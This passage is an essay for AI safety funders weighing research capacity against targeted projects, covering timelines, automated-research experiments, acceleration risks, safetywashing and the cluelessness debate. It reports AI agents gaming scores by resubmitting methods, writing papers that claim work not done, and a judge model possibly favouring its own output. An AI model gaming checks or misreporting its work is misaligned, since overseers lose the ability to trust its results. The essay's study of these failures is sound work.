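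In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They based this largely on METR's estimate that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50% and says plans should work either way. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes such forecasts, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google that show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work.

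Someone who began an 18-month training path that November would finish in May 2028. Automated research might not settle everything by then, but a funder who takes even Zvi's odds seriously would find it hard to give the two-year date less than a 14% chance. If companies or governments deliberately paused AI development for three years, trainees who would otherwise have arrived too late could have most of those years to work, so training is partly a bet that efforts to slow AI will succeed.

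### What automated researchers can do

Besides the delay, AI may be able to do the trainee's job by the time she is ready. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested this on ten known faults in AI models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules).

For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a way to retrain a small model and wrote the code. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A separate program scored the result on several public tests. The agents saw one another's scores and kept trying for up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions.

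The leading method improved the model on all ten faults, as measured by a test the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. They did no better when they started from a human idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $128, not counting the chips.

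The contest favored the agents. The researchers submitted 30 ideas in all and couldn't revise them after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so the optimizer's curse again explains some of the lead. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also found that the agents had cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. Still, the gap between $4 and $150 is large enough to remain after a substantial correction. For faults that someone can already measure, training more people to search for remedies now looks like a poor investment.

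Agents did much worse when they had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one on the personas of language models and one on detecting when data have changed. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 in credits and access to chips to answer each question, then asked researchers who had written the original papers to review the results. The reviewers scored the two attempts 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

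The agents did all the engineering, though most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to fail at it. They even proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own, but they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests and didn't return to them. One planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both left more than half of their credits unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

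Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and his coauthor Narayanan had also argued publicly that AI will change the world slowly. But a larger test from October 2026 points the same way. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 papers and to set the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each wrote all 15 follow-ups. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed an honesty check, most often because they claimed work that the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

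The papers were mostly on physics, chemistry and quantum computing, and a paper failed the honesty check if it broke any rule. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and was also one of the nine agents being tested. It passed 11 of its own 15 papers on honesty, while six of the other eight agents never passed. The best agents may be improving quickly at honesty, or the judge may favour its own work.

Agents that choose their own questions also have trouble finding important ones. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI reviewers rated five papers by such agents as roughly good enough for a workshop, but low in novelty and generality.

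### Judgement, compute and organizations

Automation can make a trained person more or less valuable. Suppose a project needs four weeks of engineering and one week of judgement about what to study and what the results mean. A researcher who does both finishes ten projects in a 50-week year. If agents do the engineering and she spends a week checking their work on each project, she finishes 25. Someone who can only do the engineering now competes with a $4-an-hour agent. So the case for human capacity now depends on people having good judgement, which is harder to teach in 12 weeks than programming.

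In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute give a reason why this judgement matters particularly for safety. They are concerned with questions that people themselves tend to get wrong, such as whether a set of tests shows that a new model is safe. Training rewards agents for research that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistake in hundreds of studies, which then seem to confirm one another. In most sciences later experiments would expose the error, but here a company might already have deployed the dangerous system by then.

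Some expect that people will eventually assess AI research much as a funding body assesses the results of a grant. But adding reviewers helps only if the new ones can catch errors the others miss. If all the reviewers share a blind spot, ten will approve the same false result as readily as one. A funder would get more from paying for better methods of checking, or for reviewers with different training, than from just adding more reviewers.

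Funders can spend money saved for computing without waiting for researchers to be trained, and they can move it freely between risk models, as they can with other savings. Forethought points out that once AI can do a job, a funder can employ as many copies as she can afford without recruiting them. In Cook and Corlouer's model, if a warning let funders spend a tenth of their money in the final six months before AGI, the expected result was 36% better than with no warning. But the prospect of a warning also meant that the best schedule spent money faster in the years before it, so it wasn't a reason to save more.

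At $4 an hour, $1 million buys 250,000 hours of agents' work. But if every 50 of those hours need one hour of a researcher's attention at $150, 43% of the money has to go to researchers. The funder also needs a company to sell her access to its best models just when the company has most use for them itself. Saving money for compute is therefore a good idea if agents soon acquire the judgement they lacked in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. If they don't, she could end up paying for thousands of papers that nobody has time to check.

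An organization that already has reviewers, tests, secure computers and agreements with AI companies could put that money to use within weeks. How it arranges the agents' work may matter too. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on flattery, agents closed 23% of the gap to a perfect score when they could read one another's results and 17% when they couldn't, though each setup was run only once. Organizing the work well won't by itself give agents good judgement, since Kirgis and colleagues saw the same failures after changing both the model and the software around it. But having a working team shortens the delay, because adding agents to it takes much less time than training new researchers and finding them jobs.

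If the decisions that matter most are two years away, paying for computing and another experienced reviewer for such a team looks better than funding another class of fellows. With five or ten years, there is time to train people, and the funder should ask which problems agents are likely to neglect. Agents make the fastest progress where someone has already written a test, and most tests measure the behaviour of a single AI system. Nobody has a comparable test of whether citizens still influence their government. Cheap AI labour will therefore tend to go to work on the narrow model, and a political scientist who can work out what to measure under the broad one may become more valuable as agents improve.

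## Whether added capacity can do harm

A researcher who finishes training in time can still make things worse. The case for funding capacity depends on the assumption that any such harm is too small to offset the good. A funder can test that assumption most easily when someone has explained how the harm would happen.

### Staff and ideas that speed up AI development

Many skills that safety researchers learn are also useful for building more powerful AI. Graduates of a safety programme can join the teams that train frontier models, and a technique that makes a model easier to control can also make it a better product. Both can speed up AI development, which leaves less time to solve the remaining safety problems.

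The best-known example began as research on giving AI systems goals that nobody can write down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people, about 900 times, which of two short clips looked better. OpenAI later used the same method on language models. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI then used the method to train ChatGPT, whose success drew far more money into AI.

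Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He thought it had sped up AI only modestly, and that holding it back would have delayed some of the progress until a later, more sudden jump.

Funders can also speed up AI development by supporting a developer directly. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from influence over how OpenAI handled safety and governance, so in effect it was buying capacity. Two years later OpenAI set up a commercial arm, and it became one of the leading developers of advanced AI.

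OpenAI might well have done all this without the grant. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledges when they started it in 2015. But OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations, nearly a quarter of which came from the grant. Microsoft and other investors provided the much larger sums that paid for its later models, so the grant probably didn't make those models arrive much sooner. It's harder to say whether the influence was worth the price. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year former OpenAI staff, including some safety researchers, founded Anthropic, another frontier AI company.

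A funder can attempt a rough calculation of whether a training programme does net harm. Suppose the programme adds 25 people to safety work and 10 to work on making AI more capable, not counting people who would have entered either field anyway. It does net harm only if each of the 10 does more than 2.5 times as much harm as each of the 25 does good. If 1,500 people work on safety and 30,000 on capabilities (the second number is invented), one more person makes a much smaller proportional difference to capabilities than to safety. With logarithmic returns, the programme does net harm only if a 1% increase in capabilities work does more than 50 times as much harm as a 1% increase in safety work does good.

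This is fairly reassuring about ordinary graduates, but less so about exceptional ones. A single graduate who discovers a better way to train models or founds a frontier company could outweigh all the others combined.

Acceleration does the most harm under the narrow model, where a few more months of research before a company builds a system it can't control might prevent the catastrophe. It also does harm under broad models, because legislatures adapt slowly, but a few months are less likely to be decisive there.

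### Safety scores that rise with capability

Researchers can sometimes improve an AI system's score on a safety test just by making the system more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined how common this is. They combined language models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single measure of capability, then compared it with the same models' scores on safety tests. On many of the safety tests, including a popular test of truthfulness, the more capable models usually did better. On some others, capability had little connection with the score, and on a test of hazardous knowledge the more capable models looked more dangerous.

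Suppose a new training method raises a model's safety score from 60 to 70 but also makes the model more capable, and other models of that capability score 68. The added capability could account for eight of the ten points. If the company presents all ten as progress on safety, the funder has helped it build a stronger model and reassure its regulators. New researchers may be especially drawn to this kind of work, since a fellow with 12 weeks to produce a paper needs something she can measure quickly.

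A safety result can still have value if it correlates with capability. A more capable model may be less likely to give dangerous medical advice by mistake, although companies have their own reasons to pay for that. Researchers can also design tests that separate safety from capability. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren and other colleagues first established what a model believed and then pressured it to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but weren't more honest. A funder could ask applicants to show that their results reflect more than greater capability.

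Misleading scores do the most harm under the narrow model, because a company could rely on them and release a system it can't control. Few of the proposed remedies for gradual disempowerment depend on how one AI system scores on a test.

### Solving the problems that everyone can see

Even real progress on safety can do harm. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, distinguishes problems that company leaders and policymakers understand from problems they overlook or find obscure. Leaders probably won't deploy an AI system while they can see that it has a serious unsolved problem. If researchers solve the visible problems, deployment comes sooner, leaving less time to solve the hidden ones. Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems may have low or even negative value.

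His conclusion depends on leaders being willing to wait. Suppose extra researchers would solve the last visible problem in four years instead of five. The hidden problem has a 40% chance of being solved within four years and a 50% chance within five, and a good outcome requires solutions to both. If the company would wait for the visible problem to be solved, the extra researchers lower the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 40%. But if there is a chance *w* that the company would deploy after four years whether or not the visible problem is solved, the chance of a good outcome without the extra researchers is only 0.5 × (1 − *w*). The extra researchers therefore raise the chance of a good outcome if *w* is above 20%.

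That condition isn't hard to meet when several companies are racing. Work on visible problems may also produce methods and experienced people that help with the hidden ones. Still, the argument is a good reason to care about what trainees work on. Dai would rather have them work on hidden problems, or explain those problems well enough that leaders take them seriously.

Added capacity probably does the most harm when it fixes a narrow, visible problem and leaves a broad, hidden one unsolved. A model that deceives its developers is an obvious reason to delay a release, but gradual disempowerment can happen through systems that work exactly as their owners want. A programme that trains people only to fix misbehaving models might therefore remove a reason for delay and bring forward the conditions in which people lose their influence.

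### Resistance to a movement that gathers influence

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, describes a different kind of backfire in *Towards More Cooperative AI Safety Strategies* (2024). He calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that increase its power, such as raising money, recruiting students, placing people in governments and companies, and favouring applicants who already share its concerns. Ngo doesn't accuse anyone of being selfish, and accepts that people often need some power to do good. But outsiders can't easily check anyone's motives, and societies have strong defences against groups that try to gain control.

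Research capacity includes much of what Ngo lists. In *How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington* (2023), Politico reported that a group funded by Open Philanthropy was paying for fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies while Congress was considering rules for AI. An opponent of those rules could now attack the fellows' funding instead of their arguments.

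Formal influence can also disappear when someone tries to use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him, including two with ties to effective altruism, were losing their seats. This is weak evidence for Ngo's claim, because OpenAI's staff had other reasons to want Altman back, including loyalty and the value of their shares.

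A movement that avoided all influence would achieve very little, and its opponents also have money and lobbyists. Ngo advises putting more effort into competence and into legitimacy, for example by informing the public. A funder could follow this advice by publishing her grants, supporting some of her critics and choosing advisers for their knowledge rather than their beliefs.

Resistance matters most under the broad model, because many of its remedies require public consent. If voters see AI safety as one faction's bid for power, even a sensible law on human oversight may fail. Under the narrow model, a few technically respected people inside the leading companies might be enough to carry out the remedies. The AI safety movement could also contribute to the concentration of power that some broad models warn about.

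### The argument from unawareness

Since these harms have known mechanisms, a funder can at least guess how large they are. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, is more concerned with consequences that people picture only vaguely or haven't thought of at all. He concludes that we aren't justified in preferring any action to any other if we judge actions impartially by all their consequences, counting the welfare of everyone affected, however distant in space or time.

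Under his normative premise, a funder can justify such a preference only if she has some reason to expect that an idealized version of herself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give the training programme a higher expected value than the alternative. She doesn't have to do the sum herself, but it isn't enough that funding the programme seems sensible or follows a good rule of thumb.

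According to the conceptual premise, she has no such reason if her understanding of the consequences is too coarse. Someone who rolls a die is uncertain of the result but can list all six possibilities. A funder who thinks about "a world in which AI takes over" is grouping together a vast number of futures that she can't list, some of which may be far better or worse than others. Any precise value she gives the group is arbitrary, and DiGiovanni thinks an informal best guess can be arbitrary in the same way.

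He therefore represents value as a range. Suppose a training programme is worth anything from −20 to +30 compared with doing nothing, depending on what the funder assumes where she has no evidence. She has no better reason to choose the midpoint, +5, than many other values. If she discovers another benefit worth 1, the range becomes −19 to +31, and she still can't tell whether the programme is better than doing nothing. For the same reason, she can't ignore the unknown effects and decide on the basis of a small known benefit.

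The empirical premise is that our understanding is this coarse for every pair of actions. DiGiovanni thinks people can trust their intuitions when they understand the relevant mechanisms deeply and have a record of success in similar situations. Neither condition holds for superintelligence or for civilization after it spreads into space. People who try to do the most good have also repeatedly reversed their judgements because of what Bostrom calls crucial considerations, so there are probably more to find. The possibilities they have noticed so far aren't a fair sample, because people may tend to notice the ones that interest them.

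DiGiovanni rejects the reply many people would give, that unknown good and bad effects cancel out, because not knowing whether the effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance. For example, discovering a new danger of movement building would give the funder reasons to expect more such dangers and perhaps some reasons to expect more benefits. It would be a remarkable coincidence if these reasons were equally strong.

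He is less certain about the rest of the argument. He says he feels relatively confused about the normative premise and about when a best guess is legitimate, and he expects new criticism to be most useful on those two points.

### Why neither kind of capacity escapes

If we don't know enough to choose well, building capacity for people who will know more seems like a natural alternative. DiGiovanni divides such efforts into two kinds. High-footprint efforts change a lot in the world, for example by building a movement, promoting values or gaining influence over AI companies and governments. Low-footprint efforts change as little as possible apart from the resources and knowledge of one's successors. They include saving money, making contact with a few influential people who have very similar priorities, and doing research but sharing it selectively.

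The case for high-footprint efforts is that the future will probably go better by our standards if powerful people share our values. But power takes many forms, including access to advanced AI, influence over armies, and bargaining strength. Someone who gains one may lose another. A movement that warns about AI can draw the attention of people who want to use the technology. A campaign to help the United States win the AI race might protect democratic values but still do harm overall by making misaligned AI more likely.

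One of his examples shows that the value of a movement can be unclear even if it mostly pushes in the right direction. Suppose a movement shifts 10 percentage points of probability from takeover by a rogue AI to a good future, and one point from that takeover to rule by a malevolent regime. If the good future is worth 100 and the takeover 0, the movement is worth 10 − 5 = 5 when the regime is worth −500, but 10 − 20 = −10 when the regime is worth −2,000. A funder who doesn't know which figure for the regime is more reasonable can't tell whether the movement helps, even though she knows it's ten times as likely to produce the good future as the regime.

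Low-footprint efforts have smaller side effects, but DiGiovanni doesn't think a donor can ignore them. Other donors might copy her decision to save and leave urgent, very valuable work unfunded. Research might make one strategy so prominent in her mind that she later chooses it over a better one. He expects these concerns to sound like nitpicks, and replies that people tend to give too much weight to the effects they intend.

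He accepts that wiser successors might find something that is good by their own standards, and that they would then know whether to do it. But the funder has to decide now whether to create and equip them. That decision has its own consequences, which might include closing off something that would have worked, and she must weigh them with what she knows today. She can count the chance that her successors will do better as a benefit, but she can't rely on a conclusion they haven't reached yet.

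In August 2026 DiGiovanni told a reader it was plausible that people with much more evidence and better ideas about the cosmos could justifiably compare some actions, though he added that getting there seemed really hard. So research might eventually solve the problem, but a funder who pays for it today doesn't know how long it will take or what damage people will do along the way.

Another reader doubted that the dangers of promoting wisdom and cooperation could outweigh the benefits most people see in them. This doubt seems reasonable for small, quiet efforts. If a donor keeps $100,000 in a savings account for a year, the chance that others imitate her with disastrous results is hard to estimate, but that doesn't make it as important as what she could later do with the money. DiGiovanni would ask how she knows this once she counts every consequence for the rest of time, and she could offer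 little more than intuition.

### Deferring to a better-informed self

One objection is that treating options as impossible to rank leads to strange choices. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, raised a problem about people who have no preference between two things and still have none after someone slightly improves one of them. In a funder's version of the problem, she can't rank two possible futures, X and Y, and saving 1,000 more lives in either wouldn't change that. A coin toss she can't see determines the result of each grant.

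| Choice | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Grant 1 | X, with 1,000 more lives saved | Y, with 1,000 more lives saved |
| Grant 2 | Y | X |

Both grants give her an equal chance of X and Y, and Grant 1 seems clearly better because it also saves 1,000 lives. But if she learned how the coin had landed, she would again be comparing X with Y and have no preference. Because she knows this in advance, she has to either pass up a reason to save 1,000 lives or prefer a grant that her better-informed self wouldn't prefer. Someone who can always rank X and Y doesn't have this problem, because Grant 1 then has the better result for at least one side of the coin.

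Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, show that the difficulty isn't limited to such puzzles. Suppose nobody can rank an artist's life against a banker's, even when the artist's life is made slightly better. In the first lottery, a coin flip decides which of two people becomes an artist and which becomes a banker. In the second, both become artists with the slightly better life on heads, and both become bankers on tails. Each person is better off with the second lottery, because she has the same chance of being a banker and a better life if she is an artist. Yet neither outcome of the second lottery is better overall than either outcome of the first.

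We have to reject at least one attractive principle. We could deny that a lottery that is better for everyone is better overall, that a better lottery must have some better outcome, or that the lives are unrankable. The three authors disagree about which to reject. Spears takes the result as an argument against unrankable options, and the other two each give up a different principle.

DiGiovanni replies that none of this shows which action has the better expected consequences. If a funder can't say whether her training programme will do more good than harm, a proof that she ought to have a preference doesn't show which preference she should have. This seems right, although the objection still makes his view harder to accept.

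This may be a fairly small problem for DiGiovanni's version. Tarsney and colleagues suggest a weaker principle for people who think unrankable options have several acceptable rankings. On any complete ranking of the two lives, at least one result of the second lottery is better than both results of the first, though which one depends on the ranking, so we can call the second lottery better. Since DiGiovanni also thinks in terms of many acceptable valuations, he could probably say the same. The idea of deferring to a fully informed self is also disputed. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson reject it in cases like Hare's, and would take the grant that saves the extra lives.

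A more ordinary kind of deference fits research capacity better. A patient can reasonably follow her doctor's advice without reading the medical studies, because the doctor's opinion is evidence. Similarly, a funder can save her money and defer to her later self, who should know more in a year. If she can still make the same grant then, waiting looks at least as good as acting now, even though she can't predict what she will learn.

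This argument works only if the old option stays open and waiting has no important side effects. DiGiovanni denies that the funder can know the second condition holds. With AI, the first often fails too, since a company may make its decision before the year is over. The argument also supports saving money and doing quiet research much more than building a movement, because a movement changes the world while the funder is still learning.

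### How coarse is too coarse?

Ngo has objected that even fairly simple decisions involve things we can't model precisely or haven't thought of, and presumably we aren't clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni answers that there is a principled threshold, which we cross when our understanding is so coarse that the comparison between options depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He thinks everyday decisions usually stay below this threshold, but promoting the impartial good doesn't.

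Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, doubts that anyone knows where the threshold lies. He imagines a train heading to a country where people's preferences are no better justified than their opposites. Each stop is a decision, and the decisions become gradually less clear. The first is whether to press a button that would certainly cause human extinction, and nearly all the passengers are sure that they shouldn't. Later decisions include whether to stop a hostile superintelligence, prevent a nuclear first strike, and try to make the US government take nuclear risks more seriously. The last one Buhler names is whether to build an AI safety community.

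Even the early stops are complicated, because a hostile AI that tried to wipe out humanity and failed might leave the survivors much better prepared for the next attempt, just as small forest fires can prevent large ones. That effect seems negligible when the attacker is a superintelligence that would very probably succeed. It matters more when the attack is weaker, but Buhler's narrator can't say exactly where it becomes decisive.

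Buhler doesn't claim to have found a real decision that lies safely before the border, so DiGiovanni's conclusion about our actual choices could still be true. A reader pointed out that the extinction button is an easy case because its description already includes the long-term result. If some real decisions are clear enough, they are more likely to be limited actions with well-understood effects than efforts to build a community. Doubts about the threshold could therefore support some targeted projects more readily than the most ambitious kind of capacity.

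A threshold may also be the wrong idea. Suppose there are 100 acceptable ways to value the consequences, and capacity is better than a project under all of them. If the funder discovers one more under which the project is better, her preference for capacity suddenly loses its justification. Magnus Vinding, one of the winners of an essay competition on DiGiovanni's argument (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*), favors preferences that come in degrees. In one of his formulas, the strength of a preference is the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges divided by the sum of their half-widths.

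For example, if capacity is worth between −20 and 40 and a project between −60 and 70, the midpoints are 10 and 5 and the half-widths are 30 and 65. The strength of the preference for capacity is 5/95, or about 0.05, which is very slight. If further research narrowed both half-widths to 5 and left the midpoints unchanged, the strength would rise to 0.5. Vinding suggests that research and flexible resources, both forms of capacity, may do well by such a standard.

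Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, found graded preferences interesting but thought the edges of the ranges were "hopelessly fuzzy". This is a serious problem for the formula because moving the top of the project's range from 70 to 90 raises its midpoint to 15 and reverses the preference, and nobody could confidently say which number was right.

### Starting from particular reasons

Aitchison (2026), in *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, rejects DiGiovanni's standard. Someone considering giving £1,000 to an effective malaria charity can see a modest reason to keep the money and a strong reason to give it, because it may save a child's life. She may be unsure how the gift would affect economies, ecosystems and the animals the child will eat. Aitchison argues that she should start with the reasons she understands, and reach a conclusion about the world's total welfare only if she can.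 Even if she can't, the child's interest in living remains a good reason to give.

DiGiovanni objects that people can divide up the effects in different ways. We could set aside the uncertain effects on all animals and conclude that saving the child is good. But a reader of Aitchison's essay asked why we shouldn't instead consider only the animals this child will eat, setting aside even the child. We would then conclude that the donation is bad. Aitchison answers that reasons come from well-supported causes and effects, which people can't invent by regrouping them. This answer rules out far-fetched chains of events, but it doesn't obviously rule out the animals, since most people eat meat.

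DiGiovanni also accepts that we have some reasons for almost any action, but he denies that we can tell whether they outweigh the reasons against it. He says we have positive grounds to expect weighty considerations on both sides, not just that such considerations are possible.

If Aitchison is right, research capacity gains less than malaria nets do. There is good evidence that nets save children's lives. But a training programme's clearest effects are on the fellows' skills and careers, and the claim that it lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on much longer chains of events. DiGiovanni himself says that people who set aside the effects they can't assess should arguably prioritise causes with near-term benefits.

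### Targeted projects are no safer

If DiGiovanni is right, his argument counts equally against targeted projects that a funder judges by their total consequences. A test for deceptive AI might prevent a takeover, or it might lead a company to deploy a system that fails in some other way. The future after a prevented takeover might be wonderful or terrible. Doing nothing also affects the future, so it isn't a safe alternative. The funder therefore can't cite unawareness as a reason to choose a deception test over a training programme, nor can she choose the programme because she thinks its flexibility protects it from unknown consequences.

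Even someone who accepts ranges of probabilities may be able to rule out some grants. Elliott Thornley, who won the competition, pointed out that an option that isn't best under any acceptable set of probabilities is usually worse than some random choice between the others. In the first numerical example, where capacity was worth 4, a coin toss between the two targeted projects would beat capacity for the same reason that an even split did. Clifton doubted that people could identify such options in practice, and noted that an option can be best under one set of probabilities and terrible under another. The example also leaves out the distant consequences that trouble DiGiovanni.

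The competition drew 76 essays, and Aldred and Tremlett report that none significantly changed the judges' minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so this result is weaker evidence about the strength of the replies than it would otherwise be.

A funder who accepts DiGiovanni's argument can still act. He applies it only to impartial altruism and other very far-reaching values, so she can still be honest and compassionate and keep her promises. She could also adopt a more limited aim, such as lowering the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 20 years. That aim would set aside most of the distant future, so she couldn't claim to have shown that her grants are best for everyone who will ever live. DiGiovanni would add that people know little about how to steer AI even over that period.

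The distinction between high and low footprints is still useful with the limited aim. A reserve of money or a small, discreet study provokes little resistance and is unlikely to help developers much. But outsiders can't correct research they never see, and a fund that never publishes its plans may look more like a bid for power once someone discovers it. A large public training programme is easier to check, but it sends more people into AI companies and gives opponents more to attack.

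## Whether capacity should be the default recommendation

A funder can treat capacity as her default in at least three ways. She can fund it without looking for anything better. She can compare her options and choose capacity only when she can't tell which is best. Or, if her budget is large, she can reserve a minimum share for capacity each year and compare options for the rest. Reserving a share is much easier to justify than giving without comparing.

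### Giving without comparing

Comparing grants takes time that a donor could use in other ways. Take a donor with $5,000 who would need 40 hours to compare a training programme with the available projects. If she instead did paid work at $50 an hour and donated the wages, she could give the programme $7,000. A project would have to do 40% more good per dollar than the programme to justify the comparison. A foundation with $10 million could spend $100,000 on the same question and would only need to find a project about 1% better.

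The cost of analysis is therefore a good reason for a small donor to have some default, but a very weak one for a foundation. Instead of defaulting to capacity, the small donor could default to a fund whose managers compare grants professionally and can choose a targeted project when it looks better. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026) that she and Moskovitz always meant the research behind their giving to be shared infrastructure for other donors. A donor who uses that research spends almost nothing on comparing grants.

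A donor who gives to a fund takes on its managers' view of the risks. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a new fund that will spend only a small minority of its money on matters beyond catastrophic risk, such as digital sentience. For now the fund excludes biological and nuclear risks that don't involve AI, partly because its team has little expertise in them. A donor whose credences differ a lot from the managers' could spend an hour reading a fund's grants before giving to it.

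### Breaking ties

A funder who chooses capacity whenever two options tie can't lose much by her own estimates. If she treats estimates within 10% of each other as a tie, she gives up at most about 10% of a grant's value. In return, she gets people who may prove useful for something she hasn't thought of. That benefit is a reason to favour capacity only if she left it out of her estimate, since otherwise she would be counting it twice.

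Deciding what counts as a tie is harder. In the earlier example, the funder's estimates had typical errors of 4 for the technical project and 2 for capacity. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the difference is about 4.5, and the two estimates were only 1 apart. A funder who treats every difference smaller than its typical error as a tie will choose capacity nearly every time, effectively without comparing the options. She should first correct each estimate for its unreliability, then break ties only between corrected values that are close.

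Even then, she might prefer a different tie-break, choosing the grant that will teach her more within a year. That will often be the project.

### Reserving a share

Foundations have a reason to reserve a share of their funding for research capacity in advance. A training programme needs money for several years before anyone can judge it, and without a reserved share, a programme officer who has to show results every year may cut it first.

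The reserve can also protect against misjudging what capacity is worth, at little cost. The table uses the earlier example, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and square-root returns.

| What capacity achieves, compared with the right project | Best share for capacity | Loss from giving it nothing | Loss from giving it 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as much | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| A fifth as much | 7% | 4% | 2% |
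| Half as much | 32% | 18% | 1% |

A 20% reserve is a good choice for a foundation that has no idea which row is right, because it can lose at most 5%. But that figure assumes square-root returns, which make the first dollars spent on anything look very productive. If returns were constant and capacity were worth a fifth as much as the right project, the same reserve would lose 13%.

A reserve also gives staff a reason to relabel their grants. Someone who wants to fund a study of deceptive models can call it a two-year fellowship on deceptive models and charge it to the capacity budget. If other funders already pay for plenty of training, the foundation's reserve only adds to the surplus. The foundation would do better to set a minimum for the whole field and fill whatever gap other funders leave.

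### Why one option would suit every risk model

People in effective altruism use the phrase "suspicious convergence" for a claim that the same option is best for two quite different purposes. What is best for one purpose is seldom best for another, so someone who concludes that her favourite grant is best for both may have been looking for reasons to keep it.

If a funder ranks ten grants under two risk models and the rankings are unrelated, there is a 10% chance that the same grant comes first in both. With five unrelated models, the chance is 1 in 10,000. Agreement is more likely in practice because real rankings are usually related, since a well-run organization tends to be good at several things. It is also more likely when there are fewer grants. If there are two grants, and their values are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between the models, the same grant comes first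 under both two-thirds of the time.

The best reply is that capacity can be the best choice overall without being the best under any one model. In the earlier example where capacity is worth 6, it is second best whichever model is right, but it comes out ahead when the models are given equal credence, so no coincidence is needed. The claim that a training programme would beat a good deception project even if the narrow model were certainly right is much stronger and needs much better evidence.

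It's also reasonable to be suspicious when a funder changes her mind about the risks but keeps her grants the same. Suppose she started a fellowship because she expected a deceptive AI to take over, and now thinks gradual disempowerment is more likely. If she keeps the same mentors and curriculum and only rewrites the strategy document, the new reason probably isn't why she funds the fellowship. The design that best suited her old belief would rarely also be the best for her new one. She could be biased and still be right to continue, but she should ask somebody with no stake in the programme.

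### Building without using

A movement can also spend so much effort on growing that it never does the work it was growing for. Peter Hurford (now Peter Wildeford) called this the "meta trap". *Thoughts on the meta trap*, a later post that adds further traps, uses "meta" to mean promoting effective altruism in the abstract and hoping that recruits will do good projects later. This definition excludes research into which causes matter most.

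On that definition, a standing team of evaluators is in little danger, because it runs evaluations while it waits for a better question. The danger is greater for a programme whose graduates mostly go on to recruit and train others. Each extra step between the grant and a result is another place the plan can fail, and the funder may not notice for years.

We can estimate when capacity building should stop. Suppose an experienced researcher spends a year training others, which adds one equally good researcher to the field 1.5 years after the training begins. The experienced researcher gives up a year of research, so the newcomer has to work for at least a year before the critical decisions to make up for it. Training is worthwhile only if those decisions are more than 2.5 years away. If the training adds only half as much research capacity, the decisions have to be more than 3.5 years away.

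Supporters of capacity can fairly answer that a field should build capacity first and use it later, not train people forever. With enough time, it makes sense for the first trainees to train others. But the plan needs a date for switching from building capacity to using it, because a funder who always thinks the decisions are about ten years off will always conclude that she should keep building.

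The problem is worse if every donor follows the same advice. If a field's results are proportional to the square root of the product of its spending on building capacity and its spending on using it, an even split is best, and a field that puts 90% into building achieves only 60% as much as it could. In such a field, funding capacity may be good advice for the first donor but bad advice after many others have followed it, so anyone who recommends it to all donors has to keep checking how many already have.

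### Choosing between fellowships

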